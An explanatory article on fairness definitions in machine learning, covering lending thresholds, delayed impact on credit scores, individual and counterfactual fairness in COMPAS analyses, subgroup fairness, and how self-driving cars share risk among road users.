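| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Under the first two rules, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Demographic parity reversed this gap. Equalized odds was expensive because it limits the accuracy for every group to that of the group the scores predict worst. That made loans slightly harder to get for reliable borrowers of every race.

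Equal opportunity cost 7.2% of the maximum profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost. The gap can be much smaller, as in the three-band example, where the cheapest versions of the two rules cost 65 and 75 out of 675. The percentages are better for comparing rules than for estimating a real lender's costs, because falling behind on any account is far more common than defaulting on a new loan, which the researchers estimate at about 2%. All three fairness rules require treating the groups differently, which Regulation B, the US rule against credit discrimination, may not allow.

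The interactive page by Wattenberg and colleagues lets readers work through this comparison. It shows invented applicants, each with a score from 0 to 100, in a blue group and an orange group. A repaid loan earns the bank $300 and a default costs it $700, so lending is profitable when the chance of repayment is above 70%. Readers can set the approval thresholds or click a button to apply one of four rules.

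The lender makes the most profit by holding the blue group to a higher threshold than the orange group. A single threshold for both groups gives the orange group fewer loans. Under demographic parity, which equalizes approval rates, blue applicants who would repay are less likely to get a loan than orange applicants who would repay. Equal opportunity removes that difference. It is slightly less profitable than demographic parity here, but was far more profitable in the FICO study.

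The likely reason is that blue and orange applicants are equally likely to repay, so the bank can approve them at equal rates without ignoring a difference in risk. The groups' scores are distributed differently, and because their most profitable thresholds also differ, the same score must mean a different chance of repayment in each group. A student who tries only this exercise could conclude that demographic parity costs lenders little profit, or that lenders should normally use separate thresholds. Neither conclusion follows if the scores are calibrated and repayment rates differ, as in the three-band example.

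### What a loan does to the borrower

The figures so far treat a loan as good for whoever gets it, but a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than before. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a model of this. In their simulation, repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score by 75 points, defaulting lowers it by 150, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. The average change for a borrower whose chance of repaying is *p* is

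75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150

which is zero when *p* is two thirds. The bank in the three-band example needs 80% to break even. Loans to people between these two points lose money for the bank but raise the borrowers' scores on average, so this is where demographic parity can do the most good. Below two thirds, both sides lose.

Only 60% of borrowers in group B's low band repay, so borrowers in that band lose 15 points on average. The single threshold raises group B's average score by 25 points across all 1,000 applicants. If the bank lends to 300 more people from the low band, the gain drops to 21 points. Liu and colleagues call this relative harm, because the group still gains but by less than it would have without the rule. Active harm means that the group's average score falls. If 70% of the low band repaid instead, each extra loan would, on average, cost the bank 0.5 and raise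 the borrower's score by 7.5 points.

Refusing loans to more applicants in group A would cut that group's gain from 44 points to 32 and leave group B's at 25. The gap between the two groups' scores would then grow more slowly, but only because group A gained less.

Liu and colleagues ran the model on the same 2003 credit scores, for Black and white borrowers only. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, partly because the simulated white group was more than four times as large, which made it expensive for the bank to comply by refusing white applicants. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, demographic parity didn't lower the Black group's average score. The bank then needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so it lends more cautiously to everyone, and equal approval rates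 don't lead it to approve applicants with such low scores. Equal opportunity didn't lower the group's average score in either case.

They also prove that neither rule is always better than the other. Demographic parity can harm a group that equal opportunity would help, and the reverse can also happen. Equal opportunity can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if the bank was already approving a larger share of that group's reliable borrowers than of the other group's. If a bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, it lends that group too little, and either rule is then more likely to help.

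Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank with a good model of these effects could directly maximize the disadvantaged group's average score, within a limit on lost profit. In the three-band example, this bank would keep its single threshold, since the only people left to approve in group B would lose points by borrowing. But a credit score is a narrow measure of how well someone is doing. A loan that pays for a degree might be worth a default, and a refusal can deprive a family of a home without changing its score. The paper's model also covers only one round of lending.

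Valdrighi and colleagues followed up by asking whether fairer lending could eventually be profitable for the lender. In the three-band example, a first loan to an applicant with a 79% chance of repaying costs the bank 0.05 on average, but a second loan could make up for it. If repaying the first loan raises the applicant's chance of repaying the next to 85%, the second loan earns 0.25 on average. If the applicant defaults, the bank refuses the next application and loses nothing more. The second round is therefore worth about 0.2 on average, which more than covers the cost of the first. The low band is too risky for this, because each first loan there costs 1 on average and a second loan can't earn that much.

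In their simulations, a repaid loan added 37.5, 75 or 150 points, and they looked at how the lender and the applicants fared afterwards. The Rawlsian rule could lower the threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to about 620, 580 or 550 respectively before the lender's and applicants' interests conflicted. Keeping the threshold higher than that left at least one side worse off later and neither better off. The gap-narrowing rule didn't have this advantage in the case they tested, because the lender lost more by refusing white applicants than it gained from new Black borrowers.

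A lender's measured results can also improve while its loans harm borrowers. In another simulation, credit scores could never rise, and each default lowered a borrower's score by 150 points. The lender's results improved as it approved more high-risk Black applicants, according to a measure that penalizes refusing people who would have repaid. Many of these borrowers defaulted and their scores fell, so refusing them later could count as correct.

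### Gaps in approvals, prices and scores

Most of the racial gap in mortgage approvals disappears when researchers compare applicants with similar finances. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential US data that included recommendations from automated underwriting systems, which assess applications without using race. Minority applicants had lower credit scores and more debt relative to their assets or income. Such risk factors explained all but 1 to 2 percentage points of the gap in lenders' refusals. The software was also less likely to recommend approving minority applicants, and risks that the researchers could detect only through its recommendations explained at least part of the remainder. The 2024 working-paper version concludes that unequal treatment has mattered less in recent years than earlier research suggested.

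In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024) studied nearly all US mortgage applications and found large racial and ethnic gaps in approvals and prices. The gaps shrank when they accounted for creditworthiness but remained economically meaningful.

Older data suggest that some of the bias came from people. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary of research on 2009 to 2015, reports that lenders who met applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than other comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Government-backed companies guaranteed the loans, so a lender who turned away a qualified applicant gave up profit for no reason, which the researchers took as a sign of human prejudice. They estimated that it kept 0.74 to 1.3 million people from getting a loan.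 The 6% may not be far from the more recent figures. If lenders reject 20% of comparable applicants, a rate 6% higher is 21.2%, a difference of 1.2 percentage points.

If these studies are right, ending unequal treatment by loan officers would close only a small part of the approval gap. The rest resembles the gap between 80% and 50% in the three-band example, where the bank is unbiased. Demographic parity would require lenders to close that part too.

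Equal approval rates can coexist with unequal prices. If the bank in the example charged the low band enough to earn 2.67 on each repaid loan instead of 1, it would break even there, provided the higher price didn't cause more defaults. It could then approve 80% of both groups at no cost to itself, but the 300 new borrowers in group B would cover the cost through higher prices. According to the title of the NBER summary, minority borrowers paid more even when an algorithm set the terms. Loan sizes can differ too. Fortune (2019) reported on a programmer who called Apple's new credit card sexist because it had offered his wife a much lower limit than his.

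The scores themselves are harder to judge. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, Bakker and colleagues found that 61% of Black people fell seriously behind on a payment in the next four years, compared with 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people. By the standard of calibration, the scores are too high for Black borrowers. The company behind the score had found no such gap, but it had guessed people's race from their postcodes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced the company's result and traced most of the discrepancy to that method. They also note that Blattner and Nelson found no calibration gap among mortgage applicants, so the gap may not exist for every kind of loan.

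People who always pay on time get the opposite result. The Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, reports from the same research that among 25-year-olds with spotless records before and after being scored, Black people's scores averaged over 30 points lower than white people's. That gap shrinks by more than half by middle age. As in the COMPAS dispute, a score can understate a group's average risk while still rating its most reliable members too low.

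Short credit histories, or thin files, make the second problem worse. Bakker and colleagues cite Blattner and Nelson's finding that thin files group minority borrowers who repay reliably with riskier ones. Having no file is a smaller problem, since about 91% of Americans have one by age 30, with little difference by race.

Suppose half of group B's applicants, drawn evenly from the three bands, have files too thin for the bank to tell them apart. The bank can only give all 500 the same score, the group's average repayment rate of 74.5%. The score is calibrated, but it is below 80%, so the bank refuses everyone with a thin file and group B's approval rate drops from 50% to 25%. The bank would have approved 250 of the applicants with thin files if it had better information.

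The bank would lose an average of 0.275 per loan if it lent to all 500. But on Liu and colleagues' figures, the borrowers' scores would rise by an average of about 18 points, because 74.5% of them would repay and average scores rise when more than two-thirds do. Equal approval rates would therefore be more likely to help people with thin files than people with long records of missed payments, and each loan to someone with a thin file would add to the credit history the bank lacked.

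## The case for comparing individuals

A reliable borrower whom the bank refuses gains nothing when it approves somebody else from the same group. Some critics of group definitions conclude that decision-makers owe fairness to each person, and that group averages are the wrong way to measure it. Hedden's coins support this view by showing that fair predictions can produce unequal group rates. Equal rates can also hide unfair treatment, and Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) give several examples in *Fairness Through Awareness*. A firm whose auditors count interviews can satisfy demographic parity by inviting enough minority candidates, while passing over the strongest ones. A decision-maker can also satisfy it by deliberately picking unqualified members of a minority, so that their failures seem to justify excluding the group later.

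### Leaving the trait out

The simplest way to treat people as individuals is to delete race from the file. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness, or blindness. It is easy to do and to check, but it often achieves little, because other facts in the file also indicate a person's race.

In the earlier example of a bank that scored people by neighbourhood, 80 of the 100 white applicants lived in North and 80 of the 100 Black applicants lived in South. Someone who knew only an applicant's postcode could guess their race correctly 80% of the time. If the bank also knew two equally informative facts, perhaps the applicant's school and favourite shops, and the three clues went wrong independently, going with the majority would give the right answer 90% of the time. With five such clues, it would be 94%. A model trained on repayment records never has to guess race explicitly,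 because it only has to learn which postcodes, schools and shops go with missed payments.

A stricter rule would also ban proxies, meaning variables that stand in for race, but people disagree about what makes something a proxy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four accounts, which give different answers for postcodes:

- If a strong correlation with race is enough, postcodes in a segregated city are proxies.
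- If a proxy must predict the outcome only because it correlates with race, postcodes probably aren't proxies, since they also track income.
- If what matters is whether past injustice produced the correlation, postcodes are proxies because of housing discrimination.
- If intentions matter, the answer depends on why the lender uses them.

The first account could also rule out using income, which correlates with race. That might backfire, since the bank in the example turned away reliable Black applicants by ignoring income.

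Ignoring group membership can also cause mistakes. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into engineering and whose less talented students go into finance, while the majority does the reverse. A firm that looks for talent among finance students without considering their group will find the majority's most talented students but the minority's less talented ones.

### A measure of how alike two people are

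Dwork and colleagues propose a rule now known as individual fairness, which says that people who are alike in relevant respects should receive like decisions. To make this precise, they assume a measure *d*(x, y) of how different two people are for the task at hand, from 0 for people who are the same in every relevant way to 1 for people who have nothing relevant in common. Decisions can involve chance, so each applicant has some probability of approval. For a yes-or-no decision, the rule is

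|P(approve x) − P(approve y)| ≤ *d*(x, y)

for every pair of applicants. Giving everyone the same chance always satisfies it, so the bank looks for the most profitable set of probabilities that does. This is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve efficiently.

Suppose Maya has an 82% chance of repaying and Luis has a 78% chance. As before, the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so on average it would gain 0.1 by lending to Maya and lose 0.1 by lending to Luis. With a threshold of 80%, it approves Maya and refuses Luis. Suppose the measure counts each percentage point of difference in their chances of repaying as 0.1, up to the maximum of 1. Maya and Luis are then 0.4 apart, so their chances of approval can differ by at most 40 percentage points. The bank could give Maya a 70% chance of approval and Luis a 30% chance, which would reduce its expected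 profit from the pair from 0.1 to 0.04.

The result depends on how the distance between applicants is measured. If Luis's estimate is lower only because he grew up in a neighbourhood that banks once redlined, a regulator might disregard the difference. The distance would then be 0, and both applicants would have to get the same chance of a loan. A bank that set its own measure could instead treat everyone above 80% as entirely different from everyone below it, and its existing threshold would then meet the definition of fairness.

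Dwork and colleagues therefore want the measure of similarity to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. They admit that justifying the measure is among the hardest parts of their approach. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking a panel of experts to compare a small sample of pairs, although no sample can guarantee that the rule holds for every pair. Comparing files item by item isn't enough either. In an example from *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), a young, obese person and an old, fit one look very different but may be about equally likely to have a stroke. Any such judgment also relies on what happened to other people with similar files, so this kind of fairness still depends partly on group statistics.

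The rule also places few limits on how people who are not similar are treated, as *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes. Dwork and colleagues show how a hostile lender could exploit this. For example, 100 of 1,000 people might belong to a minority, and the measure might split the 1,000 into two clusters by credit score, with 90 of the minority and 90 of the majority in the lower one. If the lender replaces a reasonable offer to the lower cluster with an insulting one, it drives away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority, while still treating similar people alike. For such cases, Dwork and colleagues would require equal rates across the two groups and keep the similarity rule only within each group, which brings back demographic parity.

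### Changing race in a causal model

Counterfactual fairness compares a person with themselves. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Answering that question takes a causal model, which states what affects what. A simple one for recidivism is

race → policing → prior arrests → score

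A person's own offending also affects their prior arrests, but in this model race doesn't affect offending.

Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in heavily policed neighbourhoods and a quarter elsewhere. In this crude model, Black people live in the heavily policed neighbourhoods and white people live elsewhere. If a Black defendant has 4 prior arrests, we first infer that the defendant committed 8 offences. We then change the defendant's race in the model but keep the 8 offences. Finally, we calculate that the defendant would have had 2 arrests instead of 4. If the tool adds 10 percentage points of risk per arrest, the score falls from 40% to 20%, so the tool is unfair to this person. A tool that added 5 points per estimated offence would give 40% either way, but it would need the defendant's race or neighbourhood to estimate the offences.

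In symbols, with *U* for the unrecorded background factors and *X* for the rest of the file, the requirement is

P(*S*<sub>A←a</sub>(*U*) = s | *X* = x, *A* = a) = P(*S*<sub>A←b</sub>(*U*) = s | *X* = x, *A* = a)

for every score s and every other group b. The left side describes the score the person gets as a member of group a, and the right side the score the same person would get as a member of group b. Kusner and colleagues insist on comparing individuals because an average effect of zero could mean that a tool harms half the people and favours the other half.

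They tried the method by predicting first-year grades from survey data on 21,790 American law students. The typical error was 0.873 on the study's scale with all the data and 0.894 without race and sex. Two counterfactually fair versions had errors of 0.929 and 0.918. If the causal model was right, deleting race and sex did not make the predictions fair, because test scores and earlier grades still reflected the effects of race.

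That condition is the main weakness. In the arrest example, the records show 4 arrests but not whether police catch half or a quarter of offences, and the fair score depends on which is true. Kusner and colleagues accept that many models fit the same data and that even experiments could not fully show which one is correct.

It is also unclear how much counterfactual fairness adds to the group criteria. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. A 2024 reply, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, disagrees. Kusner and colleagues had proved that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity under certain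 conditions, for instance when the person's file and group fully determine the background factors that the tool uses.

### Whether prior arrests are a legitimate path

Kusner and colleagues also allow a version of their definition in which only some causal paths count as unfair. Their example is a university where women are rejected more often because they apply to more competitive courses. Someone who thinks applicants choose their courses freely can accept that path and still object if sex affects how the university judges applicants to the same course.

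Researchers usually divide the gap in scores between two groups into three parts. A direct effect runs from race to the score without passing through any other recorded variable. An indirect effect runs through something that race influences, such as prior arrests. A spurious effect comes from factors that are correlated with race but not caused by it. For example, if Black defendants are younger on average and the tool gives young people higher scores, part of the racial gap is due to age.

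In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) estimated all three for the Broward County records, assuming that race can affect prior offences and charges. The figures show how many percentage points higher the rate was for non-white defendants.

| Effect | COMPAS prediction | Actual reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6.0 | −0.1 |
| Indirect | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| Spurious | 3.8 | 3.2 |

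Under their rule, an effect along an illegitimate path must be zero, while an effect along a legitimate path must match the effect on actual reoffending. If prior arrests are illegitimate, the whole indirect effect of 7.7 points counts against COMPAS. If they are legitimate, only the excess over the 5.1-point effect on actual reoffending counts, about 2.7 points. Treating no path as legitimate leads to demographic parity, and treating every path as legitimate leads to predictive parity.

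A court has a reason to allow prior arrests, since they help predict new ones. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) found that removing the indirect effect from predictions on the COMPAS data reduced ranking accuracy by around 12%, compared with 6% for the spurious effect and almost nothing for the direct one. But prior arrests also partly record where the police were looking, which is a reason to disallow them. Statistics can't settle this choice, and a court may have to make finer distinctions than direct, indirect and spurious. In *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), a single figure for the spurious effect is too coarse for a court's list of allowable attributes, because that figure combines two background factors.

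COMPAS doesn't use race, so the 6-point direct effect probably comes from questionnaire answers that the public data leave out, and some of those might be legitimate too. The direct effect may therefore be less clear evidence against COMPAS than it seems, even though race has almost no direct effect on actual reoffending that could justify it.

### The 2025 study of COMPAS

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) used an algorithm to search the data for causal structure, rather than assuming that race affects prior offences. They then used background knowledge to choose among the causal diagrams that the algorithm had not ruled out. Where the data allowed it, they attributed correlations to hidden common causes. In the resulting diagram, no path leads from race to prior offences, the charge or the score, and race is linked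 to them only through unrecorded factors.

Even a complete diagram may not determine the size of an effect, so the researchers calculated the range of values compatible with the data. They reduced every variable to two values, such as two or fewer prior offences versus more than two, and counted a score above 5 as high. The table gives 95% ranges in percentage points, with signs chosen so that the three effects add up to the raw gap.

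| Comparison | Raw gap in high scores | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants vs all others | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Over 30 vs under 30 | −20.2 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
| Men vs women | 6.3 | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

The narrow range for race adds little information. The diagram sets the direct and indirect effects to zero, so the spurious effect has to account for the entire raw gap. Under that assumption, COMPAS is counterfactually fair to Black defendants by Kusner's definition, despite a gap of 25 points. But Rho and colleagues argue that a spurious effect can still be unfair, because an algorithm could infer something like a defendant's postcode and use it against Black people.

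Their own example shows how much the result depends on the diagram. If race affects where people live, and where they live affects how often police arrest them, the postcode is part of an indirect path. Plečko and Bareinboim assumed something close to this when they found an indirect effect of 7.7 points in the same county's records. Bareinboim co-wrote both papers, so the discrepancy reflects different assumptions more than a dispute between rival groups of researchers.

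The results for age and sex were less conclusive. The spurious effects could be large in either direction, so it is unclear whether background factors raise or lower the scores of older people or men. The table suggests that being older directly lowers the score, but another estimate of that effect ranged from −23.5 to 0.1, which just includes zero. Rho and colleagues warn that a different search algorithm could produce a different diagram, and that comparing Black defendants with everyone else gives no specific information about other groups, such as Hispanic defendants.

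### Whether race can change on its own

All these calculations change a person's race and keep some other things fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) that this misunderstands what race and sex are. They compare them to religion, where certain beliefs and practices are part of being Catholic rather than effects of it. If heavy policing is likewise part of what it means to be Black in America, it is a mistake to draw a causal arrow from race to policing, or to ask how the same person would have fared as a white person with everything else unchanged. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone has to choose which imagined worlds to compare and decide how close they are to the real one.

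Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, researchers already swap the names on job applications, which changes the race an employer perceives. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger also defends causal tests that focus on signals of race. This is a good answer for employers who read names, but it works less well for COMPAS, which doesn't use race as an input and where the worry is about the effects of years of policing, which changing a name wouldn't undo.

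*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) instead proposes "backtracking" counterfactuals, in which the researcher keeps the causal laws fixed and considers what earlier conditions would have had to differ for the person to belong to another group. This avoids assuming that race can change in isolation, though somebody must still decide which earlier conditions to vary.

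### Groups within groups

A less demanding way to protect individuals is to apply the group tests to many smaller groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) show in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* why testing race and sex separately isn't enough. A bank that approves only Black men and white women could pass both tests while rejecting every Black woman and white man.

| Approvals | Men | Women | Total |
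|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A bank can satisfy demographic parity for race and for sex while refusing every Black woman and every white man. Milder versions of this occur in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports that common fairness repairs, including post-processing, often satisfy the tests for single traits while leaving substantial violations for combinations of traits.

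As with calibration, no imperfect tool can pass the test for every possible subgroup, so Kearns and colleagues apply it only to subgroups that a simple rule can define from protected traits. Even so, 18 yes-or-no traits can combine in 262,144 ways. They prove that finding a violation is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary machine-learning methods can often do it. Their procedure uses two competing programs. One searches for the subgroup with the worst violation, and the other adjusts the decisions to reduce it. On a crime dataset with 18 protected traits, the procedure roughly equalised false positive rates across a large class of subgroups while still making useful predictions.

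The test protects small subgroups less because it multiplies each gap by the subgroup's share of the population. With a limit of 0.01, a subgroup that makes up 2% of applicants could have an approval rate 50 percentage points below the average and still pass. Some weighting of this kind is hard to avoid, since a rate calculated from a handful of people mostly reflects chance.

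## Self-driving cars and the sharing of risk

The loan and bail cases depend on predictions that may be wrong, whereas the classroom dilemma about a self-driving car is only about whom to endanger. The impossibility theorems don't apply to the dilemma, because they concern fallible scores and groups with different base rates, and it has neither. Rules for distributing harm can still conflict, depending on the paths open to the car, but they all lead to the same choice if one path is safest for everyone and equally safe for all.

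On a real road, the car can only estimate where other people will go, so the dilemma becomes a question about how to share risk. Its detector may also have missed somebody, so error rates matter here too.

### Surveys of what the car should do

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans, run in 2015 with between 182 and 451 people in each. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval of the sacrifice depended on how many pedestrians it would save, and averaged only 23% when it would save one.

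People were less keen to own a car that minimises casualties. When they imagined riding with a relative, their median likelihood of buying one was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protects its passengers. This is a social dilemma, in which people want others to use the cars that save the most lives but would rather ride in one that protects them. A law could resolve this dilemma, but most respondents didn't want one, and their median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 to 21 if the government regulated its choices.

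Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that a law requiring self-driving cars to minimise casualties could lead to more deaths by delaying the switch to safer cars. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country, self-driving cars would halve that number, and the law would prevent another 5 deaths a year. If the law delayed the switch by one year, 500 more people would die, and the law would take a century to prevent as many deaths. The researchers also caution that attitudes could change, since they surveyed people at the very start of the public debate.

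*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions through an MIT website from visitors in 233 countries and territories. Each scenario shows a car whose brakes have failed and two possible outcomes, and visitors click on the one they prefer. The scenarios vary nine factors: whether the potential victims are humans or pets, how many there are, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve.

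Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely than old ones to survive, so visitors choosing between the two spared the young about three times in four. Visitors had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status. Nearly half a million visitors also filled in a questionnaire, and no difference in their age, education, sex, income, politics or religion reversed any of the nine preferences. The strength of the preferences varied between countries. The sample is huge, but it may not represent the public because visitors chose to come to the site.

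A German government commission had already rejected one of these preferences in its 2017 ethics code for automated driving. According to Awad and colleagues, rule 7 puts human life above animal life, as the visitors did, but rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age. The code leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. The researchers don't think governments have to follow public opinion, but warn of a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children.

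Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, doubt that the public disagrees with the German rule. Visitors to the website had to choose between, for example, a man and a woman, and could not answer that sex shouldn't matter. Bigman and Gray put simpler versions of the questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, and gave about half of them a third option of treating both groups equally. Among those who had to choose, 87.7% saved women over men, but 97.9% of those with the third option chose equal treatment.

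That option might have been popular only because it didn't mention killing. In a second survey, Bigman and Gray described a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). Lawbreaking was the exception, with 53.1% preferring to spare people who obeyed the law. Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the website had made visitors choose between Black and white people. The total might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

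A car can obey the German rule by not recording anyone's age or sex. In lending, leaving out race achieves little because postcodes can stand in for it. A program that chooses a car's path from people's positions and speeds has fewer such proxies.

### Dilemmas as tests

Some researchers have used moral dilemmas as benchmarks, which in machine learning are sets of data with a measure of how well a program performs on them. They score a program by how often it makes the choice most people made. Three of the Moral Machine's creators went further and proposed using its data to automate such decisions by a kind of vote. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, calls this a category mistake, because the score measures agreement with a survey, not whether a decision is right.

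The argument depends on how philosophers use dilemmas. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967, in a paper about abortion. Many people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone onto the track to stop it, although the same number die. Philosophers compare such cases to look for a principle that would explain the different reactions. Foot suggested that duties not to harm people usually outweigh duties to help them. On this view, a dilemma is useful because it has no agreed solution, so it is a poor source of correct answers.

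Someone who believes there are no moral facts could reply that public acceptance is the best standard available. LaCroix grants this, but thinks researchers often present a measure of acceptance as a measure of ethics. He worries that companies could then advertise a car as ethical because it did well on trolley problems. A more practical objection is that a benchmark's correct answer can depend on the survey's wording. In Bigman and Gray's surveys, adding one option changed the majority's answer from "save women" to "treat them equally".

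Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that cars distribute risk all the time through their position on the road. They are replying to engineers and philosophers who dismiss trolley dilemmas on the grounds that such cases are rare and a car in trouble should simply brake. Their argument draws on the "statistical trolley problem" from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*.

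Suppose a self-driving car passes between a cyclist and another car. Keeping slightly further from the cyclist lowers the chance of hitting the cyclist from 5 in a million to 3 in a million, but raises the chance of hitting the other car from 2 in a million to 3 in a million. Any one pass will almost certainly end without a collision, but over 100 million passes the change means 200 fewer collisions with cyclists and 100 more with cars. Whoever programs the car's lane position has made a choice much like the one in the classroom, even if they didn't think of it that way.

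Krügel and Uhl asked people in Germany to place a self-driving car between two other road users, using a slider with 99 positions. The middle position made a crash least likely, and participants had to assume that any crash would kill everyone involved. On average, they moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, by about two positions for each extra passenger. They also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant.

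Participants made similar choices when they imagined riding in the self-driving car, although leaving the middle increased their own risk. This suggests people may be more willing to accept a small extra risk for others than to accept the certain death described in the 2016 surveys. The evidence is limited because only 1,807 of the 4,104 people who started the survey answered both comprehension questions correctly, and nobody had to buy or ride in the car.

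### The Munich planner

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned these choices into software at the Technical University of Munich. At each step, the program generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one poses to everyone nearby, including the car's own occupants. It rules out any path above a maximum acceptable risk, so the car might stay behind a cyclist instead of overtaking. Among the remaining paths, it picks the one with the lowest combined penalty for risk, discomfort and delay. If every path exceeds the maximum, it compares them on risk alone.

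The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

*R* = *p* × *H*

The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and is based on how often similar collisions caused serious injuries in American crash records. It depends largely on how much a person's speed changes in the impact. If road users A and B have masses *m* and speeds *v* and collide at an angle α, the change for A is

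Δ*v*<sub>A</sub> = *m*<sub>B</sub>/(*m*<sub>A</sub> + *m*<sub>B</sub>) × √(*v*<sub>A</sub>² + *v*<sub>B</sub>² − 2*v*<sub>A</sub>*v*<sub>B</sub> cos α)

For example, suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 15 metres per second runs into the back of a cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by only 0.6. The model uses separate estimates for people inside vehicles and people without that protection. It deliberately leaves out age and sex, which respects the German rule but means it can't allow for an old person's greater frailty.

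Geisslinger and colleagues combine four principles into one cost for each path:

*J*<sub>risk</sub> = *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>E</sub>*J*<sub>E</sub> + *w*<sub>M</sub>*J*<sub>M</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>R</sub>

The *w*s are weights, and the four terms are:

- Bayes (*J*<sub>B</sub>), the average risk across all road users, which is lowest when the total is lowest.
- Equality (*J*<sub>E</sub>), the average difference in risk between each pair of road users.
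- Maximin (*J*<sub>M</sub>), the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, an idea the researchers take from Rawls.
- Responsibility (*J*<sub>R</sub>), a discount on the risk to people who helped to create the danger.

The last term of Equation 7 is misprinted in the preprint as *J*<sub>B</sub>, which would cancel the first term and remove the average risk from the calculation.

### Three paths past a cyclist

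Suppose the car can take one of three paths, with these risks in units of one in 100,000.

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Other driver | Total | Average difference | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 3.3 | 6 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Third | 2 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 9.6 | 1.2 | 3.8 |

The first path has the lowest total risk, but two-thirds of it falls on the cyclist. The second path is the most equal, and the third has the lowest maximum risk to any one person. The second path is a case of levelling down, because all three people would be safer on the third.

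A planner that gave the same weight to average risk, equality and highest risk would still choose the second path, which would have the lowest total: 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, compared with 8.2 for the third path and 12.3 for the first. If equality had less than five-sixths of the weight of each of the other two terms, the planner would switch to the third path. It would take the first only if average risk had about 22 times the weight of each of the others. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights open and think they should come from a consensus among road users.

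The example applies maximin to risk, but the paper applies it to harm, regardless of how likely the collision is. If hitting the cyclist would do the most harm, and the same amount on every path, the paper's maximin term would be equal for all three paths. It can also favour the more dangerous path. Suppose one path has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision with a harm of 0.9, and another has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5. Maximin selects the second, although its risk is more than 5,000 times as high. The researchers allow for this by raising the harm to a power of at least 1. A power above 1 reduces the term's influence on the total but doesn't change how the term ranks the paths.

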